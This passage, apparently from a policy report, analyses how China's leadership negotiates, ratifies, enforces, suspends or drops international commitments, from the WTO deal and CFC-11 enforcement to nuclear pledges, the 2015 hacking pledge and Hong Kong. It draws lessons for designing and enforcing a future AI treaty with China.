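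Jiang then reopened the talks. He met Clinton in Auckland in September, and they agreed to aim for a deal before a WTO conference in Seattle on 30 November. Progress was still slow. The EBSCO reference article *United States and China Sign Trade Deal* dates Jiang's readiness to negotiate to two phone calls from Clinton, on 16 October and 6 November. Sanger (1999) reported that Clinton sent his negotiators to Beijing two days after the second call.

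Even then the Chinese trade minister, Shi Guangsheng, made almost no concessions in two days of meetings. The lead American negotiator, Charlene Barshefsky, asked to see Zhu and threatened to fly home if she couldn't. According to China Daily's account of the final morning, the American embassy got a call at four o'clock telling the delegation to be at the trade ministry by seven. Shi stalled for an hour. Zhu then took over the negotiation for three hours, with Shi and the vice premier for foreign affairs present. The two governments signed on 15 November, nine days after Clinton's second call.

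According to Time, the ending was less suspenseful than the Americans made it sound. Clinton had already discussed with Jiang what would justify sending the team, and the negotiators wanted Congress to believe they had fought for every concession. If so, Jiang had largely made the decision by 6 November, and Zhu's task was to settle the terms. Either way, Shi's ministry could not complete the deal alone. The top leadership had blocked an agreement for months, and then a small circle around Jiang and Zhu pushed it through over domestic opposition.

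### The 2020 investment agreement with the European Union

The EU and China launched talks on an investment agreement in November 2013. They negotiated for seven years and 35 rounds over how freely European companies could operate in China and how Beijing should treat its state-owned companies. In 2019 they set a target of finishing by the end of 2020, but a deal still looked unlikely for much of that year.

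In the last weeks of the negotiations, China made several concessions that it had long resisted. It offered better access in areas such as electric cars, private hospitals and cloud services, and agreed to more transparency about subsidies to service industries. It also promised "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify two international conventions against forced labour, a sensitive subject because of allegations about Xinjiang. On 30 December 2020, Xi and European leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, announced on a video call that they had concluded the negotiations in principle.

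No published Chinese record shows who approved each concession. The commerce ministry ran the talks, but it could hardly have made the concessions alone, because labour conventions, hospitals and cloud computing belong to other ministries of equal rank. Someone above them all had to decide, and the labour clause was sensitive enough that it was very probably Xi.

He probably did so then because Germany, whose government favoured the deal, held the EU's rotating presidency only until 31 December. Joe Biden, who had said he wanted to work with Europe on China, was due to become US president three weeks later. A deal agreed in December would show that Europe still made its own decisions about Beijing. Ministries had spent seven years on the clauses, and the leadership settled the rest once it had a political reason to hurry.

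The quick deal was only an agreement in principle, not a signed treaty, so ratification had not begun when the European Parliament halted its work on the deal in May 2021. This case and the WTO talks also may not be typical, because both negotiations reached a deal. When Chinese leaders don't step in to rescue a negotiation, it usually fades away, and nobody writes a detailed account of its last hours.

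### How concentrated authority slows things down

Both deals closed because power was concentrated, which also helps to explain why they took so long. A Chinese negotiator has little room to trade one point for another. Conceding something the Party centre has not approved can end a career, while returning home without a deal is usually safe. Shi's stubbornness in November 1999 was probably sensible for someone in that position, but it delayed the talks by several days. In a negotiation with dozens of disputed clauses, the same caution can add years.

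Decisions then queue for the attention of a few people. Zhu could spend three hours on trade terms because the WTO was the most important foreign economic question of the year. A proposal on testing AI models would compete for attention with Taiwan, the economy and appointments to the Politburo. The queue is probably longer under Xi, even though he has to delegate much of the work.

Summits are the usual way to get an issue prioritized in Beijing. The Auckland meeting restarted the WTO talks, the Hangzhou summit fixed the date for the Paris vote, and Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the AI dialogue and incident channel. Foreign governments that want a quick answer from Beijing should therefore plan around the leaders' calendar. A good proposal made two months after a summit may have to wait most of a year for the next one.

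Ministries also wait for instructions. An official who drafts an ambitious position before the leader has spoken risks contradicting him, so it is safer to keep studying the question. The gap between the AI talks of May 2024 and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 fits this pattern, since the dialogue resumed only after the two presidents had agreed to it. But the United States changed presidents in the meantime and might have let the talks lapse anyway.

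Democracies have bottlenecks too. Under the US Senate's two-thirds rule, 34 of the 100 senators can defeat a treaty, and the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. Presidents Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New START nuclear treaty on 8 April 2010, and the Senate approved it 258 days later, on 22 December. China's 113 days for WAICO look quick by comparison.

American presidents often avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making executive agreements. Obama did so with the Paris Agreement, which is how he could join on the same day as Xi. The larger difference is that the hardest step for a Chinese treaty usually comes in private before signature, while for an American treaty it comes in public afterwards, when everyone can count the senators. If the Party centre refuses an agreement, a foreign negotiator may notice only a long silence.

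### Keeping pace with AI

China took 468 days to propose, sign and ratify WAICO, counting from Li's speech to the legislature's vote, even though it wanted the organisation and joining constrained it very little. A treaty that hurt Chinese companies would probably take longer. AI developers release important new models every few months, so if a treaty took as long as WAICO and named particular systems, tests or amounts of computing power, some of its terms would be out of date before it took effect.

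A political promise can be much faster. China and the United States took at most five days in public to agree on the AI incident channel, although officials may have discussed it privately before then. The leaders agreed that the channel should exist, but they left others to settle details that its usefulness depends on, such as which incidents call for a warning.

Chinese law has a quicker route for agreements on specific operational matters. Under Article 5 of the 1990 treaty procedure law, the State Council can let the responsible department approve China's draft. China could use this route to agree on contact points, reporting forms or methods for measuring computing power without a vote in the legislature. The Party's reporting rule would still apply to anything involving vital national interests, so officials would need clear instructions on what they could agree to.

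The best design for a binding agreement is probably a short treaty with a technical annex that officials can revise. The treaty would contain the lasting duties, such as warning the other side about serious incidents. The annex would contain the details that will go out of date, such as which dangerous AI abilities to test for and how.

China has recently accepted something like this in a convention on mediation. *《关于建立国际调解院的公约》谈判过程与焦点* (Ji Xiaoxue, 2025), by a lawyer in the office that prepared the convention, describes how the first full draft laid out the mediation procedure in detail, which led to long technical arguments. The drafters cut most of the detail and left the rules for the new organisation's council to adopt later, with two expert groups to write them. If the council cannot reach consensus, it can decide most matters by a simple majority, but changing the convention requires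 consensus or, as a last resort, two-thirds of all its members.

The five rounds of talks ended after 20 months, four months ahead of schedule. So the 28 days in the table came at the end of a process that began with a joint declaration in 2022. Rules for voluntary mediation pose little threat to anyone, and China might be more guarded about rules for testing AI models.

China's record on chemicals suggests it could be slow to accept updates to an AI agreement. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, lists banned and restricted substances in annexes so that members can add new ones. When China joined, it declared that no addition would bind it until it had separately ratified the change. Members added nine chemicals in May 2009, and the NPC Standing Committee approved that amendment more than four years later, in August 2013. An AI annex on the same terms would be almost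 useless, because China would have to ratify each update before being bound by it.

Negotiators would therefore need to write the updating procedure into the treaty. Changes could take effect automatically after, say, 60 days unless a government objected, and the treaty could rule out the kind of declaration that China made about chemicals. China's legislature would approve this procedure once, when it ratified the treaty. It gave broader consent when it approved WTO membership in advance. The US Senate might be harder to persuade, because it guards its role in changing treaties.

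Some decisions are too political for an annex. If an annex set the maximum computing power a company may use, each revision would decide how far Chinese companies could advance in AI, and no official in Beijing would approve one without asking their superiors. Methods of measurement, test procedures and the definition of a reportable incident are better suited to an annex. They still matter a great deal, because how well a limit works depends on how it is measured.

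Signing something early can still help, because Xi's public backing sets the ministries to work, which can save more time than any clever drafting. But China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, and the signature alone has not brought ratification any closer. If a foreign government worried about the pace of AI has to choose, it should prefer a Chinese technical team with standing permission to revise an annex over an early signing ceremony.

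## How the Party gets commitments carried out

China can ratify an agreement in four months but take years to change what its factories and laboratories do. It has no general law on how treaties take effect at home, as Ji noted, so the leadership relies on the tools it uses for domestic policy: documents, targets, inspections, discipline and Party committees inside companies.

### From a central document to a local office

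A major policy usually starts with a document from the Central Committee, often issued jointly with the State Council so that it binds both Party committees and government offices. This document sets broad goals, and a second one names a ministry to lead each task and others to help. For the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, China set up a leading group under its environment agency with contacts in 17 ministries and other national bodies, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024). A central document can make every ministry and province write a plan, but it can't make them treat the plan as urgent, because local officials receive far more instructions than they can carry out.

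Officials pay more attention to goals that affect their promotion. Each level of government sets numerical targets for the level below and grades the leaders there on the results. Officials can go to extremes to meet these targets. In 2010 Anping, a county in Hebei province, cut electricity to homes, a hospital and traffic lights to meet its target for saving energy. But targets work only for things that superiors can count, and the officials being graded often supply the numbers.

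Inspection teams let the centre check those numbers. Central environmental inspectors started with Hebei in early 2016 and had visited every province by the end of 2017. About 18,000 officials faced punishment as a result. Inspectors can get a plant closed within days. They can also embarrass national agencies, and in January 2021 they publicly criticised the National Energy Administration for allowing too many coal power stations. But they usually leave after about a month, and a factory can then reopen.

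Officials also have reason to fear Party discipline. The Party's discipline commissions punished 889,000 people in 2024, and their state counterparts can detain suspects for months without a lawyer. Party rules make it an offence to endorse the centre's decisions without acting on them. Discipline can force officials to obey an order they know about, but it can't give them the expertise to carry it out. It also gives them a reason to hide failures from the people who could help.

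Party committees have very different powers in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them, and the Party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned companies. A private company must allow a Party branch once three Party members work there. The Party's constitution gives these branches the task of guiding the company to obey the law, but doesn't give them control of its business. The branch secretary may well be a manager paid by the owner.

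### How a banned gas came back

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991 and reported that it had met the deadline. The case is an unusually good test of Chinese compliance because the gas drifts abroad, where other countries can measure it without China's permission.

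In May 2018 an American-led team reported in the journal *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling about half as fast as before. The team estimated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, since 2013. Its measurements suggested that the increase came from East Asia, but it could not identify the country.

Scientists traced the emissions using readings from two island stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations jump above the background level when the wind blows from China. They used weather records to work out where the air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions best explained the readings. Their May 2019 study found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, China Daily reported. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The two stations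 were poorly placed to detect emissions from western China, and few stations covered the other places where the rest might have come from.

The same method later showed the emissions falling again. The researchers ran four versions of the calculation so that one model's errors would be less likely to determine the result.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Years of high emissions | 2019 |
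|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 10 |

The ranges are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within them. For eastern China, the fall from the high years to 2019 was 10,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which is too large to be plausibly explained by measurement error.

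The world figures come from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021), which used two independent networks of remote stations and corrected for unusual winds. It found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. The fall is more certain than the ranges in the table suggest, because much of the doubt about the totals comes from not knowing exactly how long the gas survives in the air, and that affects every year in much the same way. The fall also came before the COVID-19 pandemic, so lockdowns can't have caused it.

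Some of the gas might have come from an innocent source, coal burning. In *Estimation of CFC-11 emissions from coal combustion in China*, Niu, Kong and colleagues (2025) burned 21 kinds of household coal fuel, sampled a power station's exhaust and found CFC-11 in the smoke. But they estimated that coal burning in China emitted only about 234 tonnes of it a year on average, a small fraction of the increase.

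### What local and central authorities did

Yang cites a theory from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that other government policies had made the banned gas CFC-11 attractive to foam makers again. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and from 2013 it began phasing out the legal substitute for CFC-11. The substitute became expensive, and some companies secretly went back to CFC-11.

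Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency posed no great threat to these companies until July 2018, when they went public with evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces. Executives at those companies described the practice as common across the industry. One company representative said that local environment officers would phone before a city inspection and "tell me to shut down my factory", according to the trade news site Cooling Post. This is one anonymous person's account, but it describes an obvious weakness in a system where local officials both enforce the rules and depend on local businesses.

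Beijing already had some evidence of its own. China Daily reported an official count of 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, in which authorities seized and destroyed 84 tonnes. But Yang explains that regulators had not expected companies to return to the gas and lacked the equipment to detect it in foam ingredients. Regulators may have treated the cases as isolated crimes, since nobody was measuring the air to show how widespread the practice was.

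China's first public response to the campaigners was angry. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegate called their accusations baseless, although Chinese officials were already investigating the companies the campaigners had named. By November the delegation was telling the other members that China's monitoring of these gases was "extremely weak". But in May 2019 the environment ministry still denied that CFC-11 was being used in foam on a large scale.

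Enforcement meanwhile became much more intensive. China gave details in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated to the treaty's members. In late 2018 the ministry inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of roughly $34,000 each. In mid-2019 it sent its own officers to 11 key provinces to inspect another 656 companies alongside local staff, which made it harder to warn companies in advance.

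The ministry also monitored the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, which only 16 Chinese plants were producing as a by-product. From June 2019 it stationed supervisors at all of them in two-week shifts and ordered the plants to install meters that reported their output online. Ten chemical companies offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for tips about illegal activity. Cooling Post later reported that a court had jailed the head of an insulation company for using CFC-11 and fined the company 700,000 yuan.

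### Did the crackdown end it?

Montzka and colleagues thought that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explained the fall in CFC-11 emissions. But the three illegal plants that China reported destroying held only about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and enough raw material for perhaps 220 tonnes more, while eastern China had been emitting thousands of extra tonnes every year. If the crackdown did end illegal production, it must have worked mostly by frightening producers whom inspectors never caught.

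The timing also casts doubt on how much the national campaign contributed. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already falling in 2017 or 2018, and the campaign began only in August 2018. Some producers may have closed earlier, during the general environmental inspections of 2016 and 2017, which hit many small chemical plants. This is speculation, but if it is right, central pressure still helped reduce production, though that pressure was not aimed at meeting this treaty.

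So central attention probably ended most of a violation that local authorities had failed to stop for at least five years, though a campaigner told The New York Times (2021) that enforcement seemed to have worked better in some parts of China than in others. It also could not undo the damage, because the foam made in those years may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in eastern China, which will leak out slowly.

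The record since then is mixed. Using three stations inside China, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that emissions of CFC-12, a related banned gas, fell by 72 per cent, from 12,700 (±2,200) tonnes in 2016 to 3,600 (±800) tonnes in 2024. But eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year in 2021–2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, even though countries had agreed that by 2010 they would end the uses that release it.

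Factories create HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, while making a refrigerant. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required members to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that eastern China released substantially more of the gas in 2020–2022 than official reports showed.

In September 2026 a vice environment minister announced that China had exceeded its targets under the same amendment, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). His figures covered the production and use of a family of gases, so they don't refute the finding about HFC-23. Beijing has continued to tighten its rules. It raised penalties sharply in 2024, and a ministry circular took effect in March 2026. The circular covers gases that factories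 make as by-products, according to *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*, a summary by the environmental policy institute IGSD.

### The pledge of carbon neutrality by 2060

Beijing could shut down CFC-11 production with little disruption because the industry was small, but carbon dioxide comes from almost the whole economy. On 22 September 2020, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would aim to become carbon neutral before 2060, meaning that it would remove as much carbon dioxide as it emits. He also promised that emissions would peak before 2030.

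The Party published no record of a meeting before the speech that adopted the 2060 target. Xi said in March 2021 that the Party centre had made the decision after careful thought. Researchers at Tsinghua University under Xie Zhenhua, a veteran climate negotiator, had modelled ways of reaching very low emissions, so the leaders had expert work to draw on. Xi probably made the final choice, but some ministries may not have agreed to it.

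Turning the speech into plans took more than a year. In May 2021 the Party set up a leading group under Han Zheng, a vice premier on the Politburo Standing Committee. In October the Central Committee and the State Council jointly published guidance that set targets of getting 25 per cent of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 and more than 80 per cent by 2060. The State Council added an action plan for the 2030 peak. Ministries then wrote plans for energy, industry, transport and buildings, and provinces wrote their own.

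Some provinces responded by rushing to approve coal and steel projects while emissions were still allowed to rise. Others cut power to factories in the summer and autumn of 2021 to meet their annual energy targets. The Politburo criticized "campaign-style" carbon reduction in July, but coal was also running short by then. As blackouts spread, Beijing told mines to produce more coal.

State power companies were a more lasting obstacle. Yu and Ridout wrote in late 2021 that the five largest were still resisting climate policies and had slowed Beijing's programme at home. The Party appoints the heads of all five companies and has a committee inside each, but this did not make them obey, partly because the centre wanted them to cut emissions while also supplying electricity, repaying loans on their coal plants and employing the people who ran those plants.

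Financial incentives mattered as much as orders during the 2021 shortage. Price controls meant that many coal plants lost money on the electricity they sold, so they had little reason to generate more. In response, the government let prices rise further in October. The blackouts also strengthened the case for coal, and China approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal power in 2022 and again in 2023. Each year's approvals were roughly enough to match Germany's peak demand.

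The same companies helped China reach its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2024, six years early, and the country's carbon emissions have been roughly flat since then. In September 2025 Xi promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035. So the Party has carried out the parts of the pledge that involve building things much faster than the parts that involve closing things down, and a treaty limiting AI would mostly involve the latter.

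### What the Party can make AI developers do

Only a few Chinese companies can train the most advanced AI models, which makes them easier to watch than thousands of foam makers. They also need permission, money, chips and electricity, and the state has some control over all of these.

Registration is the most direct control. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services. Before registering, a company must test its model against lists of questions. Under the standard that officials use, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. A national version of the standard took effect in November 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

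These rules can keep a product off the Chinese market. But the 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. An agreement that aimed to control training would need a different tool.

State investment gives the leadership influence over where companies put their effort. In January 2025 state investors created an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Small stakes can also carry influence. In 2021 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration bought one per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received a board seat. Such stakes let officials object early to a company's plans. They also give the state a share in the company's success, which may make officials less eager to hold back a model's release.

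The Party branches in private AI companies probably matter less than the founders' wish to stay on good terms with Beijing. In November 2020, soon after Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, had criticised regulators, they halted the company's share sale two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in history. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, was among the business leaders Xi invited to a meeting in February 2025. A founder in that position would be unlikely to refuse a clear instruction from Xi, whatever the Party branch did.

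Computing centres would be the best place to enforce a limit on AI training. Large ones need land, power and official approval, and state telecoms companies own many of them. In 2025 Beijing reportedly told state-funded centres to use Chinese chips and discouraged technology companies from buying some American ones. Companies that preferred the American chips had to adjust. The government could use the same power to demand records of large training runs, although officials would need technical staff to tell whether the records had been falsified.

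### Where control over AI is weak

Open release is the hardest problem, because nobody can recall a published model and the leadership takes pride in these releases. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, celebrated Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest that anyone can download. After such praise, a company would not expect to be punished for releasing its next model. Beijing could still change course, but it would have to act before the release, and the registration system mostly checks services offered to users rather than model releases.

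Competition among provinces could weaken even a limit that the centre wanted. Local governments offer AI companies cheap computing power, subsidies and investment. Xi complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to build its industry around AI, computing power and electric cars. Chen and Gu report that one science park in Shanghai accounts for about a fifth of the national chip industry. Officials in a city with that much at stake would have strong reasons to protect its companies, as some local environment officers apparently protected foam makers.

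National AI targets also give officials more reason to promote adoption than to prevent accidents. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chen and Gu point out that the plan also calls for risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and that newer guidelines require AI agents to be safe and controllable. But officials can measure adoption much more easily than they can count accidents that didn't happen. If Beijing wanted provinces to take an AI limit seriously, it would have to give them a safety target that inspectors could check, and punish officials as severely for missing it as for missing a growth target.

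Most of these tools do not apply to the armed forces. The Central Military Commission has its own discipline inspectors, and the Cyberspace Administration has no authority to examine military models. Xi has removed many generals, but he may not know what their units are doing. In July 2023 the military's equipment department appealed for information about corruption in its purchasing going back to October 2017. If such corruption could go on for almost six years before the appeal, Xi might also be slow to learn that a military laboratory had trained a larger model than a treaty allowed.

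## How commitments are kept, suspended or dropped

The Party's enforcement tools work only while the leadership wants to keep a commitment. If it changes its mind, China can withdraw formally, suspend the talks, reinterpret the text or quietly stop complying. Only formal withdrawal has to go through the state bodies that approved the commitment.

### Four ways out

The 1990 treaty procedure law requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it, so the NPC Standing Committee has to vote again before China can leave a treaty the committee approved. Officials would presumably also report a major withdrawal to the Party centre, although Xinhua's summary of the reporting rule covers only the period before China concludes a treaty.

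China has rarely left an important treaty in this way. The best-known case is its 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union, which was to renew automatically after 30 years unless one side gave a year's notice. In April 1979 the NPC Standing Committee decided not to extend the alliance, which had long since stopped functioning. The two countries had fought on their border ten years earlier.

In *论国际条约的单方退出* ("On Unilateral Withdrawal from International Treaties"), the legal scholar Bu Lu argues that China should stop treating withdrawal as shameful and weigh its advantages and disadvantages in each case. Bu also wants Chinese law to set out the procedure in more detail, since the 1990 law currently covers it in a single sentence.

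| Way out | What the state must do | Is a Party decision enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal withdrawal | The NPC Standing Committee or State Council decides, and China notifies the other parties | No |
| Suspension of talks or cooperation | A ministry announces it | Yes, in practice |
| Reinterpretation | A spokesperson or official document gives the new reading | Yes |
| Quiet non-performance | Nothing | Yes, and it can happen without one |

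China can fail to keep a commitment without any Party decision when local officials or companies break the rules against Beijing's wishes, as the foam makers did. A policy can also disappear when officials stop mentioning it. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control did not repeat its support for ridding the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons. Xi had also left the subject out when he met Kim Jong Un that September.

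### No first use of nuclear weapons

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. Every leader since Mao Zedong has kept the pledge, and China repeated it in the 2025 white paper. No legislature voted on it, so Xi could drop it simply by announcing the change. The exception is China's pledge to Russia, which is part of a 2001 treaty in which the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. They agreed in 2026 to extend that treaty again, according to CCTV's *从四个维度读懂今年以来中国元首外交* (2026), a review of Xi's diplomacy.

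For decades the no-first-use pledge constrained China very little, because it had few warheads and using them first against the United States or the Soviet Union would have invited its own destruction. The pledge also made China look restrained. The way China stores its weapons makes the pledge somewhat more credible. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in peacetime China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles.

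The arsenal has since grown quickly. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) gives US estimates of 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. Kristensen and colleagues put the total at about 620 in July 2026 and count 350 new missile silos. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in satellite images, though they could have missed it.

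The Pentagon also expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, but such forecasts have a poor record. In 1984 US military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

China can expand its nuclear arsenal without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The expansion is harder to reconcile with its other promise, to keep its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security". But China has never defined that minimum, so it can triple its arsenal and still claim to be keeping the promise.

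Faster launches could undermine the no-first-use pledge more directly. The Pentagon says China is trying to build the ability to carry out an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire after its sensors detected incoming missiles but before they landed. If the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept the pledge. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the same equipment could simply help Chinese missiles survive an attack, and they find little evidence that the government has abandoned the pledge.

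They also report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hit China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Party's rule. No Chinese leader since 1964 has faced a defeat of that kind, so 62 years of restraint are weaker evidence than they may seem that Beijing would hold back in such a war.

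### The halt to nuclear tests

China conducted its last declared nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. China has signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty, so the moratorium depends mostly on policy, though signing obliges China not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

China has good reasons to maintain its halt on nuclear testing. A Chinese test would give the United States an excuse to resume testing, and China can maintain its existing warheads without tests. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it could also make simpler new designs with computer simulations and nuclear components it has already tested. Very different designs would probably need new explosions. The Pentagon thinks China wants low-yield weapons, which might make it more tempted to test.

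In February 2026, US Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) gives the alleged yield as 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. DiNanno also said China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. A Chinese ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless".

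The public evidence cannot establish whether the event at China's Lop Nur test site was an explosion. FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the American case, cites a US official who said the event had a magnitude of 2.75, consistent with a small explosion (FDD 2026). The test-ban organisation confirmed two small seismic events near the site that day but could not determine their cause. Its network can reliably identify only explosions above roughly 500 tons of TNT. The Norwegian monitoring centre NORSAR could not rule out a small natural earthquake.

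Satellite images show drill rigs, new buildings and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. These would help China resume testing but do not prove that it has done so or intends to. Unless the United States releases better evidence, the claim that China broke the moratorium remains unproven.

Both governments have discussed ways to build confidence, but accounts of those talks conflict. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's source, China first raised the idea of such visits. Senior Chinese officials then denied this to the Arms Control Association's magazine. The United States is also trying to get better at detecting tests from a distance, and on 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to spot low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving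 ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

An American decision could also lead China to end its moratorium on nuclear tests. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. If the United States carried out an explosive test, China could end its moratorium with an announcement and blame Washington.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Washington had been preparing sanctions, and two weeks earlier Xi had sent the Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. The pledge was a leaders' consensus rather than a signed treaty.

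The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served the Chinese state. It counted more than 60 intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so compliance cannot explain all of it. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them at the time, and the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014.

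FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. Another American company, CrowdStrike, reported intrusion attempts against seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after Xi and Obama announced it. China's hackers may have continued in smaller numbers and with more care.

By 2018 American officials thought the pledge had failed. That March the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still supporting commercial hacking. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from dozens of companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security. The military had done much of the earlier hacking, so the work may have moved to a different agency.

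China gave no reason for abandoning the pledge because it denied doing so. Its Foreign Ministry called the charges fabricated and said China had never supported the theft of commercial secrets. The pledge's wording made it hard to enforce, because an accuser had to show that the hackers meant to help a company and were not simply spying for the state.

The record fits a temporary lull better than a lasting change of policy. The threat of sanctions probably led Xi to make the promise, and military reform explains part of the fall. As the trade conflict grew in 2017 and 2018, China had less to gain from pleasing Washington.

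### Talks cut off over Taiwan

China can end a dialogue simply by announcing it. On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, left Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. The ministry said it acted because Pelosi had visited Taiwan despite China's strong opposition.

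The suspension affected binding commitments as well as informal talks. In 2000, China and the United States had signed an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases. China announced in 2022 that it was suspending cooperation under this agreement, but did not withdraw from it.

The consequences became clear in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, and his ministry said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

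Climate talks resumed after Xi met Biden in November 2022. A year later, in California, the two leaders agreed to restore military contacts and cooperate on drug control. Defence officials met in January 2024, but the regional commanders did not speak until September, more than two years after China cut off contact.

By then China had suspended another dialogue, on arms control with the United States. The two governments had held talks in November 2023, their first in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 the Foreign Ministry said China would not discuss another round because American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged mutual trust. Taiwan may have been only part of the reason. China has long argued that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals first, and Liang cites the Pentagon's assessment that Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control.

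Contacts on nuclear weapons have since resumed in other forms. American officials disclosed in September 2026 that they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and the alleged test, according to the Arms Control Association. Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty met in New York in October. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, discussed nuclear arms together for the first time, the Associated Press reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

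China's habit of cutting contacts over Taiwan began before Xi took power. Hu Jintao's government suspended military exchanges after American arms sales in 2008 and 2010. China could also suspend the new AI incident channel without a vote in the legislature. It might do so during a crisis over Taiwan, when a misunderstanding about a military AI system would be most dangerous.

### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

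In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its social system and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after Britain handed it over in 1997. Both governments ratified the declaration and registered it with the United Nations as a treaty.

On 30 June 2017, the day before the twentieth anniversary of Hong Kong's handover, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lu Kang called the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration a "historical document" that no longer had practical significance. Lu said it did not bind the central government's management of Hong Kong, and that Britain had no right to supervise the territory. A Chinese diplomat had reportedly told British legislators much the same in 2014.

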